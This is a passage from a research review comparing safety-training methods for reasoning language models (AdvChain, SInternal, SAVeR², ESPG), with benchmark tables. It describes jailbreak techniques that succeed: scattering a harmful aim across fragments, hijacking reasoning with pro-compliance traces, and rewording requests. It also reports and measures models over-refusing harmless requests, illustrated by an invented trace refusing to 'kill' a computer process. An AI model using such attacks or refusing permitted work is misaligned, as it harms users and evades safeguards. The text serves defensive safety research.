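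SafePath refused two in five harmless requests, so it might also refuse an odd collection of fragments without working out what they mean. But a general tendency to refuse can't explain all of SafePath's lead, because STAR-1 refused almost as many harmless requests and was still unsafe two and a half times as often. STAR-1's traces apply written rules to the request as worded, and here the question is worded neutrally. SafePath may have an advantage because its primer doesn't tie the model to the wording. Testing both models on harmless requests split into fragments would show how much of their safety comes from refusing the format itself.

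Fu and colleagues ran a version of that control on other models to test whether they could combine the pieces at all. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, correctly identified 100% of the harmless aims when each was split into four pieces in a 64,000-token text. With harmful aims in the same format, only 40% of its responses were safe. The model could evidently combine the pieces, but it often failed to refuse when the combined aim was harmful.

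Many recent models respond less safely when they have to infer the aim than when the text states it. Across 15 models, an average of at least 95% of responses were safe when the text stated the aim, regardless of the text's length. When the models had to infer it, the average was 55% with no surrounding text and 42% at 64,000 tokens. At that length, results ranged from 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 78% for GPT-5.2.

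More reasoning helped in this test. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B's safety rate was 12% at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. The researchers also classified the smaller GPT-OSS model's traces at 16,000 tokens and found that it had overlooked the harm in 73% of cases at low effort and 13% at high effort. Ri and colleagues had likewise found that GPT-OSS refused more with reasoning switched on, but their other three models complied more. The benefit may therefore not extend to models that haven't learned to use their reasoning for safety.

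### The snowball effect

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, attribute such failures to the training examples. SafeChain, STAR-1 and similar datasets contain only traces that reason correctly from beginning to end, so a model trained on them gets no examples of recovering from a mistake. In what they call the snowball effect, a small error can then grow with each step until the model gives a harmful answer, or a needless doubt about a harmless request can grow until it refuses.

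To measure how safety changes during reasoning, researchers gave R1-7B harmful requests from WildJailbreak, before and after training on STAR-1, and split the reasoning traces into steps at the blank lines. GPT-4o scored each step from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). The researchers kept only traces whose first steps scored 2 or less and whose final answer was harmful. In these traces, the average score began below 1.5 and often passed 4 by the end. For harmless requests that the models refused, the researchers scored helpfulness in the same way and kept traces that began at 4 or more. Average helpfulness fell from above 4.5 to below 2 in much of the second half.

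Both curves partly reflect how the researchers selected the traces. Any trace that starts safe and leads to a harmful answer has to change somewhere, and an average over many traces can rise steadily even if no single trace does. For example, if each trace jumped straight from 1 to 5, and the jump was equally likely to come at any point, the average score a fraction *u* of the way through would be 1 + 4*u*, which rises steadily. To show that small errors grow, the researchers would need to follow individual traces and compare them with traces that contained a similar error and recovered.

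R1-7B showed the same pattern without training on STAR-1's traces, so training on flawless examples can't be the original cause, though it may fail to fix the problem.

### Training on mistakes and their corrections

AdvChain's remedy is to put mistakes into the training traces. A stronger model takes an existing trace with steps *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, picks a suitable point *k*, and inserts a mistake followed by its correction:

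$$c_{\text{adv}} = (c_1, \dots, c_k,\ c_{\text{mistake}},\ c_{\text{correction}},\ c_{k+1}, \dots, c_n)$$

There are two kinds of mistake, one unsafe and one overcautious. All the wording in the table is invented.

| Part of the trace | Harmful request: reading a flatmate's messages in secret | Harmless request: killing a frozen computer process |
|---|---|---|
| Original opening | "The user wants access to someone's private messages." | "The user's computer has a program that won't close." |
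| Mistake | "She might be worried about her flatmate, so a general method would be fine." | "This is about killing, so I should probably refuse." |
| Correction | "Worry isn't consent. I'd still be helping her spy." | "A process is only a running program, so nobody is at risk." |
| Original ending | The trace decides to refuse | The trace explains how to close the program |

The dataset has 800 harmful requests from STAR-1 and 200 harmless ones from a separate STAR-1 set. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned all of each model's weights on it with the ordinary imitation loss. For comparison, they trained the same models on 1,000 examples each from SafeChain and STAR-1. They also tested the released RealSafe-R1 model, trained on 15,000 examples.

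The table's first four columns give the percentage of final answers that Llama-Guard judged unsafe. In the "hijacked reasoning" test, the model has to continue a trace already steered towards compliance. The last column gives refusals of XSTest's harmless requests, which the researchers counted by searching for stock phrases.

| R1-7B | StrongReject | WildJailbreak jailbreaks | SafeUnlearning jailbreaks | Hijacked reasoning | Harmless requests refused |
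|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.1 | 26.0 | 45.4 | 74.7 | 16.8 |
| SafeChain | 38.0 | 24.0 | 39.7 | 44.0 | 28.8 |
| STAR-1 | 6.0 | 17.3 | 28.1 | 54.7 | 42.0 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvChain | 2.0 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 18.0 |

AdvChain was about as safe as RealSafe-R1 and hardly increased refusals of harmless requests, a combination no other method in the table achieved. Its lead on hijacked reasoning is less impressive because the test resembles AdvChain's training data but not the other methods'. A stronger model made both the test traces and AdvChain's training examples by inserting an unsafe turn into a safe trace.

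AdvChain had little effect on reasoning. R1-7B's score rose by 0.6 points on MATH-500 and fell by 2.0 on AIME 2024 and 1.1 on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-4B's scores fell by 0.6 to 1.9 points on the same tests. All these changes are within sampling error. The researchers report no reasoning scores for the SafeChain and STAR-1 versions, so they don't show that AdvChain preserves reasoning better than those datasets do.

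It is also unclear how much of the safety gain comes from the corrections. A fifth of AdvChain's examples are harmless requests, which the STAR-1 set lacked and which would reduce over-refusal by themselves. AdvChain's learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ was also ten times STAR-1's published rate, and the comparison models kept their default settings. Zhu and colleagues varied the mix of the two kinds of correction and found that more corrections of unsafe mistakes made the model safer, while more corrections of overcautious ones made it more willing to help. The comparison lacks a model trained on the same 1,000 requests at the same learning rate, but with the original flawless traces.

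AdvChain's results seem to conflict with those of Zhang, Loye and colleagues, who made R1-7B safer by removing traces that considered going along with a jailbreak, whereas AdvChain adds such thoughts on purpose. The results may differ because the traces that did harm often kept the jailbreak's framing to the end, while AdvChain's always reject the mistake explicitly.

The imitation loss covers every token, including the mistakes, so the model also learns to write them. The main tests judged only the final answers and would not have detected more harmful material in the traces. Excluding the mistakes from the loss but keeping them in the text would train the model to correct errors without training it to make them.

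### Learning to judge answers

SInternal, introduced in May 2026, trains models to judge whether answers are safe rather than to refuse requests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, had noticed that safety training could make models respond more safely without making them better at recognising unsafe answers. They gave models a request, an answer and a list of safety rules, and asked whether the answer was safe. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number out of 100.

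| Distilled R1 model | Random guessing | Before training | STAR-1 | SInternal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 62.4 | 48.4 | 32.2 | 85.9 |
| 8B | 63.8 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 89.0 |
| 14B | 60.4 | 71.1 | 53.9 | 89.3 |

STAR-1 lowered all three models' performance on this task to below random guessing. SInternal's high scores are less surprising because it trains models to judge answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet both wrote its training examples and supplied the correct labels for this test.

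To build the training set, the researchers took 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak and 1,915 from STAR-1, half of them harmful. The model that they were about to train answered each request eight times. Claude then wrote a critique of the answers and a verdict of safe or unsafe. For each harmful request, the researchers kept one safe and one unsafe answer, which gave about 6,000 examples in all. If *S* is the list of rules, *x* the request, *a* the model's own answer and *c* Claude's critique and verdict, the loss is

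$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid S, x, a)$$

The answer *a* is to the right of the bar, so the model learns to assess answers, not to imitate them. The researchers then tested whether this changed how the model responds to requests. Fortress and Jailbreak-R1 are collections of jailbreaks, and H-CoT is an attack that gives the model reasoning in favour of complying. Their columns show the percentage of unsafe answers.

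| Model and training | Fortress | Jailbreak-R1 | H-CoT | Harmless XSTest requests answered | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 39.0 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 90.8 | 89.2 |
| 7B, SafeChain | 46.6 | 46.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 82.4 |
| 7B, STAR-1 | 33.2 | 15.3 | 98.0 | 77.2 | 88.8 |
| 7B, SInternal | 22.6 | 11.8 | 92.0 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| 14B, none | 52.6 | 41.5 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 88.2 |
| 14B, SafeChain | 48.2 | 32.9 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 85.2 |
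| 14B, STAR-1 | 28.2 | 5.1 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 89.6 |
| 14B, SInternal | 19.2 | 1.3 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 89.6 |

Learning to judge answers made the SInternal models refuse more often. They resisted these jailbreaks better than the STAR-1 models did and answered harmless requests more often. STAR-1 did slightly better on plain StrongReject requests, where 2.9% of its 7B model's answers were unsafe, compared with 7.0% for SInternal.

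SInternal changed MATH scores by −0.8, −0.8 and +1.4 points on the 7B, 8B and 14B models. STAR-1 changed them by −0.4, −3.4 and +1.4, and SafeChain by −6.8, −11.0 and −3.0. The researchers also report AIME 2024 scores, but they counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right, which would hide a moderate loss of accuracy.

An ablation trained the 14B model on either the verdicts or the critiques alone. With verdicts only, its rate of unsafe answers on Fortress was 46.8%, not far below the untrained model's 52.6%. With critiques only, the rate was 18.8%, about the same as for the full method. Learning to judge answers seems to help the model resist unfamiliar jailbreaks mainly when it learns why an answer is unsafe.

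Zhang and colleagues argue that the trained model applies these reasons by checking its own plans while it reasons. On WildJailbreak, GPT-4o found such a check in 50.4% of SInternal's traces, 28.4% of STAR-1's and 16.0% of the untrained model's. Almost every response with a check was safe. But visible checking explains only part of SInternal's improvement, because the published rates imply that its responses without a check were safe 58% of the time, compared with 17% for the untrained model.

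The method worked somewhat better when each model learned from critiques of its own answers. Swapping the training sets of the 7B and 8B models raised the rate of unsafe answers on all three safety tests, such as from 13.6% to 19.6% on WildJailbreak for the 8B model. This agrees with ThinkSafe's finding that models learn more from their own text, though here the model judges that text instead of imitating it.

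Nine in ten H-CoT attacks still succeeded against the 14B model. The researchers then added reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded safe answers and penalised refusals of harmless requests. H-CoT success fell to 64%, 38% and 62% on the three models when training started from SInternal, compared with 98%, 78% and 98% when it started from STAR-1. This may have harmed the 8B model's reasoning. The model solved 25 of the 30 AIME problems in at least one of 16 attempts before any of this training, and 18 after it. The reinforcement learning itself probably caused the loss, because the versions that started from STAR-1 and SafeChain solved only 18 and 17.

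### Rewards for safe reasoning after a short warm-up

SAVeR², by Sun and colleagues, uses safe traces only to start training. A strong reasoning model writes traces and refusals for 100 STAR-1 requests, and the model being aligned imitates them once. The rest of the training is reinforcement learning.

For each harmful request, the model writes several responses, and GPT-4o scores each one from 0 to 1 on four points: whether the trace assesses the request's safety (*R*_sr), whether the trace and answer are free of harmful content (*R*_nm), whether they agree (*R*_c), and whether the answer offers safe, useful advice (*R*_u). The total is

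$$R = R_{\text{sr}} + \alpha_1 R_{\text{nm}} + \alpha_2 R_{\text{c}} + \alpha_3 R_{\text{u}}$$

with all the weights *α* set to 1. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but only their rewards for mathematics and code can rely on an answer key or a test program. The safety rewards are the opinions of a language model, which another model has supplied with guidelines for each request. They also grade the trace directly, which OpenAI tries to avoid.

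The training mixes in mathematics, code and general problems and tries to stop the safety updates from damaging them. Let *g*_s be the direction in which the safety loss would move the weights and *g*_r the direction for the reasoning loss. If the two conflict, their inner product is negative, and the method removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

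Suppose a model has only two weights, with *g*_r = (1, 0) and *g*_s = (−2, 3). The inner product is −2, so the corrected safety direction is (−2, 3) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 3). The update keeps its effect on the second weight but no longer changes the first, where it conflicted with reasoning.

Sun and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind doesn't raise the reasoning loss. The guarantee covers only the problems used to calculate *g*_r. The method discards the reasoning problems that conflict most with the safety signal, to avoid weakening that signal. The guarantee therefore leaves out the problems that safety training is most likely to harm.

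In the table, trace awareness is the score on the Beyond Safe Answers benchmark, which tests whether a trace correctly identifies the risk. The general score averages AIME 2024, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and the knowledge test MMLU.

| Distilled R1 model | WildJailbreak safe: before / STAR-1 / SAVeR² | Trace awareness: before / STAR-1 / SAVeR² | General score: before / STAR-1 / SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
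| 1.5B | 56.0 / 85.6 / 98.0 | 11.0 / 29.3 / 30.6 | 45.9 / 43.5 / 47.4 |
| 7B | 53.2 / 89.6 / 98.4 | 24.6 / 45.4 / 77.9 | 65.5 / 61.5 / 64.8 |
| 14B | 56.0 / 92.8 / 100.0 | 38.4 / 57.0 / 76.3 | 73.4 / 68.7 / 73.8 |

SAVeR² changed the general score by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points, while STAR-1 lowered it by 2.5 to 4.7 points. SafeChain was far less safe, leaving the 7B model at 58.8% on WildJailbreak. The gradient correction may explain only a little of SAVeR²'s advantage in reasoning. Without it, the 7B model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench, differences within sampling error.

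The safety results in the table match a version of the 7B model that refused 42% of XSTest's harmless requests. Adding harmless examples to the training cut this to 10% but also lowered average safety from 99.0% to 96.1%. Sun and colleagues give no general scores for this second version in their main results, so the evidence for high safety, preserved reasoning and low over-refusal comes from two different models.

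Full-sized DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, also improved. Its trace awareness rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. Its answers had already been safe 94.6% of the time on the same benchmark, so most of the gain is in the traces. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

### Restoring caution after reasoning training

Some models become less cautious when developers train them to reason. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to restore that caution in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They first measured the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in four Qwen3 models without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe answers rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest. The increase was statistically significant in all but the largest model.

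For the restoration, they chose VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B. Their method, ESPG, calculates no gradients. It makes 30 copies of the model with random noise added to the weights, scores the responses of each copy, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored well. If *ĝ* is that direction, *α* the step size and *λ* the strength of a pull back towards the original weights *θ*₀, each update is

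$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, \hat g_t - \alpha\lambda\,(\theta_t - \theta_0)$$

The reward favours safe reasoning traces and answers for harmful requests, and helpful answers for harmless ones. During training, a system prompt instructs the model to refuse harmful requests, so that it gives some safe responses to reward even on difficult ones. The researchers remove this prompt for testing. Training uses only 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests.

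| Model | Unsafe responses | MATH-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.5 | – |
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4 | 93.0 |
| ESPG | 9.9 | 92.5 |
| ESPG without the pull towards *θ*₀ | 13.8 | 91.5 |
| GRPO | 15.2 | 88.0 |

ESPG returned the rate of unsafe responses to about that of Qwen2.5-3B, and the model solved one fewer mathematics problem out of 200. Pulling the model towards its original weights made a clear difference to safety. GRPO is a less useful comparison because it had 1,000 training requests and generated about a fifth as many responses.

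Latif and colleagues acknowledge that the result covers one model and one training run, and that the same Claude model assigned the rewards and judged the test. They had checked earlier versions on the same 200 test requests. Unsafe responses fell by a third, but some of that drop could be over-refusal, because they didn't run XSTest, which tests for it.

### How unfamiliar the test requests were

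A jailbreak collection that wasn't used in training is a harder test than unseen requests from the collection that was. The remedies differ considerably on this point.

| Method | Where its training requests came from | Tests furthest from its training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvChain | STAR-1, which itself draws on WildJailbreak | SafeUnlearning jailbreaks |
| SInternal | WildJailbreak and STAR-1 | Fortress, Jailbreak-R1, H-CoT and one other attack on reasoning models |
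| SAVeR² | STAR-1 for the warm-up, then three other safety collections | Three automated attacks on AdvBench requests, and a separate out-of-distribution test |
| ESPG | 30 requests | A follow-up with reworded requests |

SInternal has the broadest published evidence on unfamiliar jailbreaks, including its poor results on H-CoT. AdvChain's main results come from the usual benchmarks, except for SafeUnlearning. SAVeR², whose training requests didn't come from AdvBench, blocked 96% to 98% of the three automated attacks, compared with 84% to 92% for STAR-1. ESPG's main result is on unseen requests from two standard benchmarks.

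Rewording a harmful request can make a model much more likely to comply. Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles, and the most effective style raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's compliance from 13.1% to 91.5%. Before restoration, VibeThinker-3B complied with 58.8% of requests in the worst style.

Fu and colleagues did not test any of these four methods on requests with scattered aims. SInternal may handle such requests best, because it trains a model to examine the answer. The purpose of a harmful answer is usually clear from the answer itself, even when no single sentence in the request reveals it.
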